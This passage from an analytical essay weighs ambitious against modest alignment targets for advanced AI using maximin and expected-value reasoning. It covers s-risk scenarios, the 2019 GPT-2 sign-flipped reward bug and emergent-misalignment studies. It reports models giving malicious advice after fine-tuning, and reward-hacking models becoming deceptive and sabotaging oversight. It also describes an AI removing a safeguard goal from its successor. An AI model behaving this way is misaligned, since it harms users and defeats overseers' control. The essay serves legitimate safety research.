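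Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and found far more agreement. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have already written. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that 10% is right, because averaging human guesses narrows the range without adding knowledge.

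Some critics think the human estimates are worthless too. The head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that there are no past cases to count. But people make useful forecasts about many unprecedented events, so their track record on AI is worth checking.

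Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts of scores on several AI tests with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasts for 2026 turned out worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that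 AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

These errors show imprecision more than ignorance. If forecasters knew nothing, their mistakes would probably have gone in both directions, but almost all of them underestimated progress. Todd identified two causes of his own errors, including giving too much weight to an older and slower trend, and his forecasts improved after he corrected them. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

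Success at forecasting capabilities may not carry over to the outcomes in the running example, because how builders choose and pursue a target for advanced AI depends on politics and culture as well as technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021. The technical predictions were mostly right, including the rise of chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but the political and cultural ones were mostly wrong, such as the prediction that the internet would split along ideological lines.

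The choice of target also calls for *conditional* forecasts of how likely a near miss would be if the builders chose the ambitious target, and if they chose the modest one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to conditional questions. Even an excellent forecaster would struggle to build a track record on near misses, because the first one might leave nobody able to learn from it. Forecasters of scores on a mathematics test, by contrast, get new results every few months and can see where they went wrong.

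Evidence is therefore thinnest for the state on which the maximin choice depends. Surveys about extinction and disempowerment don't separate near misses from wide misses, so even a perfectly reliable survey figure wouldn't settle the probability of −100. A builder could reasonably hold that she has rough probabilities for the success of each target but almost none for a near miss. Rawls's condition allows for this, because it covers weak guesses as well as complete ignorance. Milnor's theorem is harder to apply, because it supports maximin only for someone who can't judge any state more likely than another. A builder who thinks wide misses are more likely than near misses doesn't meet that condition.

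### Even a rough range is information

A chooser who can't give a single probability may still be able to give a range, and sometimes that is enough. Suppose the modest target's chance of success is fixed at 0.80, as in the running example, but the other probabilities are open. Let *a* be the chance that the ambitious attempt succeeds and *q* the chance of a near miss. The expected values are then:

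- Ambitious target: 100a − 100q = 100(a − q)
- Modest target: 0.80 × 30 = 24

The ambitious target has the higher expected value whenever *a* − *q* is greater than 0.24. If *a* is 0.50 and the builders know only that *q* lies between one in a thousand and one in ten, its expected value is between 40 and 49.9, above the other target's 24. Builders who accept these values and choose by expected value therefore don't need a more exact estimate of *q*, even though it is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

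The range no longer settles the choice if *a* is also uncertain. If *a* could be anything from 0.20 to 0.60, the ambitious target's expected value could be anywhere from 10 to 59.9. The builders then most need to know how likely the ambitious attempt is to succeed. A maximin chooser would ignore that probability too, although evidence about it may be easier to get than evidence about near misses.

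Phillips-Robins goes further and argues that ignorance of probabilities is incoherent in practical policymaking. He relies on the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned a probability to every event. Commuters may say they can't put a number on the risk of a terrorist attack in the New York subway, but by taking the train they treat it as negligible. Policymakers are in the same position, because doing nothing is also a choice.

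A related argument uses bets. Suppose a builder sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if a near miss occurs, and another for 80 cents that pays $1 if none occurs. A buyer can get both for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees the builder a loss. To avoid it, she must set prices that behave like probabilities and add up to $1. She could refuse to bet, as Phillips-Robins admits many people would, but he thinks policymakers can't refuse because their situation forces them to bet.

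Neither argument shows that the builder knows any probabilities. The Dutch book shows that her prices should be consistent with one another, but prices of 10 and 90 cents would be no better informed than prices of 50 and 50. Her choice doesn't reveal what she believes either. If she picks the modest target because of its worst outcome, her choice is compatible with every pair of probabilities for which a − q is below 0.24, and with her having none at all. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, remarked that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

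Phillips-Robins replies that people with bad estimates should make better ones. This is good advice when better estimates are available. Builders can estimate their chance of achieving either target using experiments on existing systems and the record of past forecasts. They have much less evidence about near misses, so the case for discounting their guesses about those is stronger.

### How much is there to gain beyond a middling future?

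Taken literally, the *little to gain* condition fails in the running example. The minimum that maximin guarantees is 0, not 30, because the modest attempt can also miss its target badly and end in extinction. Someone who cared little for gains above that minimum would hardly mind whether humanity survived. The condition can hold only if it refers to gains above the middling future that a successful modest attempt produces. Whether it does then depends on whether a reasonable person could think that the step from 30 to 100 hardly matters.

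Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* says that, according to common sense, no future is so good that people should give up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. This intuition is only weak evidence that there is little to gain beyond common-sense utopia. On the scale used here, refusing the gamble implies only that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.1 out of 100, so even a person who values it at 30 would refuse. To show that there is little to gain, people would have to refuse much better odds, such as a 95% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction.

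In informal polls, MacAskill and Assadi asked about better odds than 0.1% and found that people generally would not accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Taken at face value, the answers imply that an ordinary life is worth more than half as much as the best possible one. However, they note that people may have refused simply because they do not want to die. Human imagination may also be a poor guide, since people did not evolve to be happy, and the best possible experiences could be much better than any that humans have had.

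The most systematic way to defend the intuition is to hold that value has an upper limit. In the simplest version, the value of a future depends on the total wellbeing in it:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the wellbeing of each individual, and f always rises but never passes a certain ceiling. A common choice is the S-shaped function tanh. If V is 100 × tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing in suitable units, then V is 76 when W is 1, 96 when W is 2 and 99.9 when W is 4. Doubling a future's wellbeing from 2 to 4 therefore adds less than 4 points to V.

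If a middling future is worth 96 instead of 30, the modest target's expected value is 0.80 × 96 = 76.8, well above the ambitious target's 48. Maximin and expected value then agree, as they do whenever a middling future is worth more than 60. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin is reasonable only when the option it selects has the highest expected value or close to it. It also exposes a weakness in Rawls's and Gardiner's approach. Their conditions may make maximin defensible only where hardly anyone would object to it, because avoiding a catastrophe means giving up almost nothing.

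A middling future might also be worth more than 30 because its inhabitants can still reach eutopia. If they have a 43% chance of doing so, its value rises to about 60 (0.43 × 100 + 0.57 × 30). Someone who wants to use advanced AI to reach a stable waystation first can therefore accept that eutopia is much better than a middling future and still think that aiming for the waystation gives up little.

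### Problems with an upper limit on value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* goes through several versions of limits on value, most of which don't make a middling future nearly as good as eutopia.

One version of the view that value has an upper limit applies the limit to the universe as a whole. The universe is probably enormous and may contain many other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens towards a ceiling is almost a straight line. Creating ten times as many good lives would therefore add about ten times as much value, as it would if there were no limit.

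A limit on the difference that humanity makes avoids this problem, but the result depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose they have separate limits of 100 and −100, and common-sense utopia around a single star scores 50. If bad things count as heavily as good ones, a single star system's worth of suffering scores −50. A civilisation that spread across all the roughly 10²² stars it could reach, and did well everywhere except for that much suffering at one of them, would score about 100 − 50 = 50. A middling future could also lose most of its value because of a little remaining suffering.

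The version that does support the *little to gain* condition subtracts the bad things from the good ones before applying the limit. A large surplus of good then brings a future close to the limit even if it contains plenty of suffering. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this version treats some futures strangely. If a million galaxies of suffering were balanced by just enough galaxies of happiness to make the total value 0, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole a near-best future.

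Defenders of a limit on goodness must also decide whether badness has one. MacAskill and Assadi think it doesn't. They imagine a future that uses all the solar system's resources to support vast numbers of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology could painlessly end civilisation before this happens, but it might instead make the catastrophe ten times as large. They find it at least fairly plausible that people should use the technology only if the chance of the larger catastrophe is below 10%. If so, ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, however much there already is.

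If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be, the choice of target depends mostly on the near misses. The accessible universe has about 10²² star systems, so if a common-sense utopia in one of them is close to the upper limit, the worst feasible future could be over 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would make the expected value of human survival negative. On these assumptions, the builders should reject the ambitious target, but they might also have to prefer extinction to the modest one.

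People who think value has no limit see an enormous gain beyond a middling future. If equal amounts of happiness always add equal amounts of value, a thriving society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what humanity could achieve in all the galaxies within reach. On this view, 30 is far too high a value for a future confined to one solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try averaging three moral views, two of which put common-sense utopia at 80 and one at 0.01. This gives about 53, below the 60 needed to make the modest target the better choice in the running example. But they warn that the result depends heavily on how one puts rival moral views on a common scale, and they don't endorse this method.

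### Value as a product of many factors

A future can fall far short of eutopia even if it is small mistakes, and not its size, that hold it back. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors:

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Each factor measures how well a civilisation does on one important matter, from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). Five candidates are its treatment of digital minds, its population size, its understanding of wellbeing, its use of resources in space, and the diversity of its ways of life. Because the factors are multiplied together, a bad mistake on any one makes the result low, even if the civilisation does well on the others.

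A civilisation that scores 0.8 on all five has a value of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is close to the 30 points of the middling future in the running example. A civilisation with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 has a slightly higher average, 0.82, but a value of only 0.1. To reach 0.9, the threshold for eutopia, a civilisation needs about 0.98 on every factor. So moving from a middling future to eutopia might mean getting five things almost exactly right instead of mostly right, and this would still triple the future's value.

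If each of the five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future that is better than three quarters of the possibilities has a value of only 0.034, about 7% of the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile (0.48).

These figures depend heavily on assuming that the five scores are independent. A civilisation wise enough to get one of these matters right would probably do better on the others too. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the average value rises from 0.03 to about 0.17. The choice of five factors is also arbitrary, and adding more makes a typical future look even worse.

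A more serious objection is that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, yet a civilisation could spread animal suffering to other planets or create digital minds and torment them. Letting the scores run from −1 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because two failures of −0.5 would multiply to 0.25 and so count as something good. A better model would have to subtract bad things in some other way. The multiplicative model is useful for showing how much a middling future might be missing, but not for judging the danger of aiming for more.

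### A scale made of gambles

Anyone who values a middling future at 30 must prefer a gamble between eutopia and extinction to the certainty of that future whenever the chance of eutopia is above 30%. Someone who finds this appalling has good reason to raise the value, and once it passes 60, expected value also favours the modest target.

A person who always follows maximin refuses all such gambles, so she can't use the scale. Her preferences violate *continuity*, the requirement that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. So neither she nor a critic trying to persuade her can use the distance from 30 to 100 to show whether the gain is small or large.

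Rawls's restricted version of maximin avoids the conflict, because a builder could accept gambles when she knows the odds, use them to measure how good each future is, and turn to maximin only when the odds are unknown. But while maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, Rawls's *little to gain* condition and Sunstein's test both require a judgement about how large the differences between them are. Someone who can only rank eutopia, a middling future, extinction and a near miss can therefore apply maximin, but she can't use Rawls's conditions to justify doing so.

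### Outcomes that nobody could accept

As Rawls words it, the *unacceptable outcomes* condition concerns only the rejected options, and it seems easy to meet because a near miss is worse than everyone dying. But his argument also depends on a contrast with the chosen option. Steigleder and colleagues state explicitly that the worst position under the chosen option must be acceptable, while the worst position under the rejected one is intolerable.

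By that standard, the condition fails in the running example even when x is 0. The modest target's worst outcome is extinction, which hardly anyone would call acceptable. A weaker condition is more useful here: the rejected option's worst outcome must be *much worse* than the chosen option's worst outcome. In the running example, the gap between them is:

min(0, x) − (−100) = 100 + min(0, x)

If x is 0, the gap is 100 points, and avoiding the ambitious target protects the builders from an outcome far worse than any the modest target could produce. If x is −60, the gap is only 40. If x is −100, there is no gap, and the builders would give up their chance of eutopia without improving their worst outcome. The condition therefore holds only if the modest target could not lead to a comparable catastrophe.

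Real policies often fail this test. Phillips-Robins notes that research on dangerous pathogens might stop the next pandemic or cause it, and that AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. When every option could lead to catastrophe, a principle of avoiding catastrophe doesn't help a policymaker choose.

Steigleder and colleagues make a similar objection to Henry Shue, a philosopher who used Rawls's conditions to argue for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Shue treats the choice as one between risking a climate catastrophe and accepting tolerable costs. They reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a working global carbon-free energy system would look like, and that the measures needed to build one may themselves carry catastrophic risks. They add that there is no single decision-maker. A country that cuts its emissions may only drive polluting industries abroad,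 or its voters may replace the government with one that abandons the policy.

Builders of AI have the same difficulty. "The modest target" covers many designs, and the worst outcome of one may be much worse than that of another. A company also cannot guarantee the world a better worst case by choosing the modest target, because a competitor may choose the ambitious one. The company's choice still affects which risks it creates itself, but −100 remains possible unless its competitors make the same choice.

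## How near misses arise under each target

The modest target improves the worst case only if the value of its near miss, x, is above −100, the value of the ambitious target's near miss. To estimate x, builders need to know how an almost successful attempt at each target could go wrong and how bad the result would be.

### Three ways for the ambitious target to go wrong

In the sign-flip case from Tomasik's Reducing Suffering, an error makes an AI minimise V, the function that scores possible futures by human values. The AI still understands human values and pursues its goal as well as before. A more complete V makes the outcome worse. If people have taught the AI to care about insects, for example, it will torment insects too.

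Tomasik hopes this case is unrealistic. A cosmic ray could change a single bit in a computer's memory, but error-correcting memory can prevent that. He worries slightly more about human slips, although independent teams could specify the values separately and compare their work. Small slips do sometimes reverse a message. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and an aide named Charles Delavan called it "a legitimate email", which did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

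A near miss can also happen without a sign flip. Suppose people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The brains it builds might suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind here than after a sign flip, because the AI isn't optimising for suffering. The total could still be enormous. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes a similar case and stresses that the AI is a maximiser, so it would put these creatures in as many places as possible. An AI that made the same mistake with only a thousand minds would do far less harm.

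The third route is through threats. An AI that cares about V will give up a lot to avoid a future with a very low score, so a rival could threaten to create one unless the AI hands over resources. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* points out that the most effective threat against such an AI is the very worst future by human standards. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) also mentions that civilisations might create suffering on purpose to extort those who want to reduce it. A rival would have no reason to make this kind of threat against an AI that cares only about paperclips. Even an AI with exactly the right values could respond to threats in a way that encourages others to make them and sometimes carry them out.

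### Tomasik's one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses the sign flip to question whether builders should give an AI concern for suffering at all. Suppose that the future will by default contain one millionth as much suffering as it could. An AI that cares about suffering can remove at most that millionth. If its sign flips, it creates as much suffering as possible. With the maximum set at 1 and the probability of a flip at p, the expected change in suffering is:

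p × (1 − 10⁻⁶) − (1 − p) × 10⁻⁶ = p − 10⁻⁶

Giving the AI this concern therefore increases expected suffering whenever p is above one in a million.

The threshold is only as accurate as the guess about the default future. If that future would contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold is one in a thousand. The calculation also leaves out happiness. Great happiness is as rare as great suffering in the default future, so an AI that tries to create it could add much more happiness than it puts at risk. In the running example, where eutopia is as far above extinction as a near miss is below it, an ambitious attempt has a positive expected value if success is more likely than a near miss.

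Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful. He thinks such concern does good among people who can study these questions further, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI.

Tomasik also argues that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people put more effort into alignment. If they make no effort, an AI won't have anything like human values, so there is almost no risk of getting them nearly right, and if alignment is perfect, there are no mistakes left. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between.

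A toy model with invented numbers shows why the shape matters. Suppose builders have a probability e of getting close to human values, and, if they do, the same probability e of avoiding a final mistake that would cause a near miss. The chance of success is then e × e, and the chance of a near miss is e × (1 − e). With success worth 100, a near miss −100 and everything else 0, the results are:

| e | Chance of success | Chance of a near miss | Expected value |
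|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 72 |

In this model, a weak attempt at the ambitious target is worse than no attempt, and an excellent one is very good. Builders would need to know how good their attempt is before they could say whether a little more alignment research would help. But the model exaggerates the danger by treating every final mistake as a near miss, when many would probably end in extinction instead. For instance, an AI that pursued some crude measure of human approval might score well on it without keeping any humans alive.

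The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. Besides his point that a nearly aligned AI might avoid the worst forms of pain, he suggests that it might misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings. It could then cause less suffering than even a fully aligned AI with ordinary human faults. But he thinks sign flips and similar cases, even if very unlikely, may be terrible enough to make near misses the greater danger. He says he has no firm opinion. The −100 in the running example therefore represents a mixture of very different outcomes.

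### Why a limited-task AI might avoid the worst

To avoid these outcomes, Arbital proposes a design principle it calls separation from hyperexistential risk. Builders should choose a design many steps away from any AI that would bring about something worse than extinction. An AI that maximises V breaks this rule because V ranks the worst futures as well as the best, so a single change turns it into an AI that minimises V.

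One apparent solution is to add a decoy. Builders could give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W treats some harmless object as the worst possible thing. Arbital's example is a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Blackmailers would threaten to print the sheets rather than to torture anyone.

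The decoy fails because the AI has a reason to remove it. Nobody would make the sheets if the AI's goal didn't mention them. An AI that wants to prevent them can therefore delete W from the goal of any successor it builds, leaving V unprotected. Builders could instead choose a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. They would then have to keep the AI from neglecting everything else while it tries to prevent the event.

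Arbital prefers an AI that carries out limited tasks and never represents human values in full. Its operators list the effects it may have on the world, and the AI avoids all others. It doesn't need to know which effects would be worst, so reversing its goal wouldn't point it towards them.

This AI would still be close to causing extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is powerful enough to destroy it if its limits fail. Arbital argues that builders can't avoid this closeness and can only try to prevent the errors that would lead to extinction. But there are far more ways to cause extinction than to cause something worse. Most simple goals, pursued without limit, would lead an AI to use up the matter and energy that people need. To create a hell, an AI's goal would have to single out a very specific kind of future. Arbital argues that because so few futures are like this,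 builders can stay well away from them.

An AI that learns from examples could follow the same principle. Human labellers would mark death and every fate worse than death as equally "bad", so the AI would never learn to tell them apart. A comment below the Arbital article points out that if this AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it wouldn't care which it chose. Another comment questions whether the separation is possible at all, because people express their values through comparisons. To learn that someone values being free of pain, an AI must also learn what she thinks of being in pain.

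Modern language models make this second problem harder. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, including accounts of torture and hell, before anyone trains them for a particular task. Anyone who builds a limited-task AI from such a model can't keep it from learning what people dread, and can only hope that the knowledge stays separate from its goals.

### How a modest target could still lead to worse than extinction

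Gloor divides the AI outcomes that contain great suffering into three groups:

| Group | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI gone bad | The AI has exactly the goals its builders wanted, but those goals are bad | The builders want to punish their enemies, or care only about humans |
| Near misses | Careful builders aim for good values and make a mistake | The AI fills space with creatures whose lives are miserable |
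| Uncontrolled AI | The AI has goals that nobody intended to put in charge | It uses suffering workers, runs detailed simulations of evolution, or fights other AIs |

An AI that only obeys can easily end up in the first group. It would torture people if its owner told it to, whereas an AI with good values of its own would refuse. Gloor imagines religious fanatics using AI to punish sinners. He also imagines well-meaning builders who give everyone alive a planet or galaxy to run without any rules, and some of the new rulers turn out to be psychopaths.

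Sotala and Gloor support this worry with history. The Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, and many people still want criminals to suffer severely. Future technology could keep a hated prisoner alive and in pain indefinitely. It could also create games full of sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt, and these characters could greatly outnumber everyone else.

They also report a more hopeful view, that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they might stop if growing it from cells became cheaper. This is a reason to think deliberate cruelty would be rare. It is less reassuring about careless cruelty, since the cheapest way of doing something may involve suffering.

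It makes sense to let x also cover an obedient AI in cruel hands. This isn't strictly a near miss, because the AI's builders have hit their target, but the running example has no other place for it, and any comparison of the two targets' worst cases has to include it.

Gloor's other argument concerns uncontrolled AI. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to limit other activities, such as running simulations, because they use material that could become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip may still take over galaxies to guard against possible threats, but it has almost no other use for their resources. It can therefore run vast numbers of simulations for the slightest gain in safety, and some of the simulated minds might suffer. Gloor expects the same of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal.

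A limited task is also an easily satisfied goal. If the AI's limits hold, it finishes the task and stops. If the limits fail, it might seize huge resources to make sure the task stays done. The argument therefore applies to the third column of the running example as well as to x, because a wide miss at the modest target may be worth less than 0, and less than a wide miss at the ambitious one.

How much less suffering results depends on whether the AI's side computations can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that pain is widespread among animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to steer behaviour. But if only minds with a particular kind of self-awareness can suffer, an AI might rarely create such minds. Gloor adds that an AI with easily satisfied goals may be easier to bargain with. Others could bargain for it to use its spare resources differently, and it might then behave more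 like a maximiser.

### The reversed reward of 2019

A real AI system once had its goal reversed by accident. In 2019, OpenAI was training a version of its language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives its size as 774 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. People picked the best of four continuations, a separate model learned to turn their choices into a reward, and training made high-reward text more likely. A penalty kept GPT-2 close to ordinary language. Ideally, the trained model would have written each continuation y with a probability proportional to:

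ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here ρ(y) is the probability that the original model would write y, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward used to train GPT-2. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the goal was reversed while the language stayed natural. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

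The accident shows that a sign error can reverse a system's goal while leaving its abilities intact, and that experts at a leading company can make such an error. It also supports Arbital's advice about labels. GPT-2 produced explicit text because people had marked it as especially bad. If they had rated it the same as merely gloomy text, the reversed goal wouldn't have favoured it.

*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the accident, considers whether such an error could survive in a far more powerful AI. One participant gives a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed, because it would misbehave while it was still too weak to stop people from turning it off. Another points out that a reversed goal would produce the worst possible future only if almost everything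 apart from the sign were right. If the AI's picture of human values were also poor, it might just use people as raw material.

Another participant started at about 1 in 3,000 and lowered his estimate to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing these arguments. A risk that small would lower the ambitious target's expected value in the running example by only 0.003 points, but it is still 33 times Tomasik's threshold. All these figures are guesses, and they mostly concern an AI that learns its goal gradually. The participant who gave the lowest estimate thought a sign error was more plausible if builders inserted a ready-made goal into an AI that was already very capable, but he doubted anyone would build AI that way.

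### Emergent misalignment

Training can also turn a model towards harm without any sign error. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that these answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

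The training set had 6,000 examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what it implied about its author's intentions seems to have mattered.

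Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of several areas, such as health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also produced the effect.

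To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because it responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. In their view, fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model imitate villains more, because villains are likely to give such answers, and the model then picks up their other habits too.

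Later work supports this explanation but does not settle the matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. By strengthening single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

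Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity that represent reckless characters. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In a result that fits the original finding less well, models fine-tuned on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the code was presented as educational material.

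The size of the effect varies greatly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible:

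Score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average score was 0.565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001 for the least susceptible, Qwen3.8-27B. Both scores are hard to interpret because Ministral also became less capable, which may have inflated its score, and Qwen's unusual design may have limited the effect of the fine-tuning method. The insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but it increased discrimination.

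Reversing the effect can be easy. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misaligned answers in one model with 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar recovery after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Some of what looks like a change of character may therefore be a response to superficial features of the training data.

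The effect does not always require harmful training data. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rises when models learn to *reward hack*, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Misalignment did not rise in training runs where the models never learned to cheat. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

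These experiments weaken a simple version of the case for the modest target. Training models on the limited task of writing code changed how they answered questions about human life. Models that have learned from human text already contain something like a villainous character, and narrow training can bring it out, so builders can't assume that an AI with a narrow task is far from one with cruel aims.

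But the experiments give little evidence about outcomes on a cosmic scale. The models only wrote text, and most of the villains they played were crude. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it sound like a comically evil character rather than a mind searching for the worst possible future. An AI that carried out the proposal to wipe out humanity would cause extinction, which is worth 0 rather than −100 in the running example. Nobody knows whether a much more capable AI would keep such a persona or act on it consistently.

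### Which values of x the arguments support

Arbital's argument supports an x of 0 or very close to it. The argument applies to an AI that has no goal based on human values, cannot distinguish extinction from worse fates, and works for people who don't want to hurt anyone. Today's language models don't clearly meet the first two conditions, and no technical design can guarantee the third.

Gloor's arguments support negative values of x, but how negative depends on what causes the suffering. If it is a side effect of an AI's computations or its owners' carelessness, x is probably between −100 and 0, assuming −100 represents a sign flip. Suffering nobody is aiming for should be much less intense than suffering an AI is trying to maximise. If the owners are deliberately cruel and control enormous resources, x could approach −100. It could fall below −100 if the ambitious target's most likely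 near miss is a universe of badly built minds rather than a sign flip.

Emergent misalignment makes an x of exactly 0 harder to defend but doesn't support any particular negative number. Under maximin, a builder who accepts that cruel owners are possible, however unlikely, has to use a negative x.

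## What maximin recommends when both targets can end in catastrophe

If x is negative, both targets can lead to something worse than extinction, and maximin favours the one whose worst case is milder. The ambitious target still scores −100, while the modest target now scores x:

- If x is −20, maximin selects the modest target.
- If x is −100, the targets tie.
- If x is −150, maximin selects the ambitious target.

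Nothing else in the table affects maximin's recommendation. A builder who revises her estimate of x from −99 to −101 has to switch from the modest target to the ambitious one, although the revision lowers the modest target's expected value by only 0.04 points.

This makes maximin harder to use. When x was 0, a builder only had to judge that a near miss is worse than extinction. Now she has to judge which of two hells is worse, such as galaxies full of badly built minds or a dictator who uses an obedient AI to torture his enemies. If she can't, she can't use maximin to choose between the targets.

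There is also reason to expect a tie, because a sadistic owner could order an obedient AI to cause as much suffering as a sign flip would. Unless the builders can rule out such an owner, the modest target's worst case is also −100. Maximin itself gives them no grounds for excluding him as too far-fetched.

The other rules respond to x differently. Here w is again the weight that Hurwicz's rule gives to the worst outcome.

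| Rule | x = 0 | x = −20 | x = −60 | x = −100 | x = −150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Modest | Modest | Modest | Tie | Ambitious |
| Leximin | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest | Ambitious |
| Minimax regret | Modest | Modest | Ambitious | Ambitious | Ambitious |
| Hurwicz's rule | Ambitious if w is below 0.41 | Ambitious if w is below 0.47 | Ambitious if w is below 0.64 | Ambitious if w is below 1 | Ambitious for any w |
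| Expected value | Ambitious | Ambitious | Ambitious | Ambitious | Ambitious |

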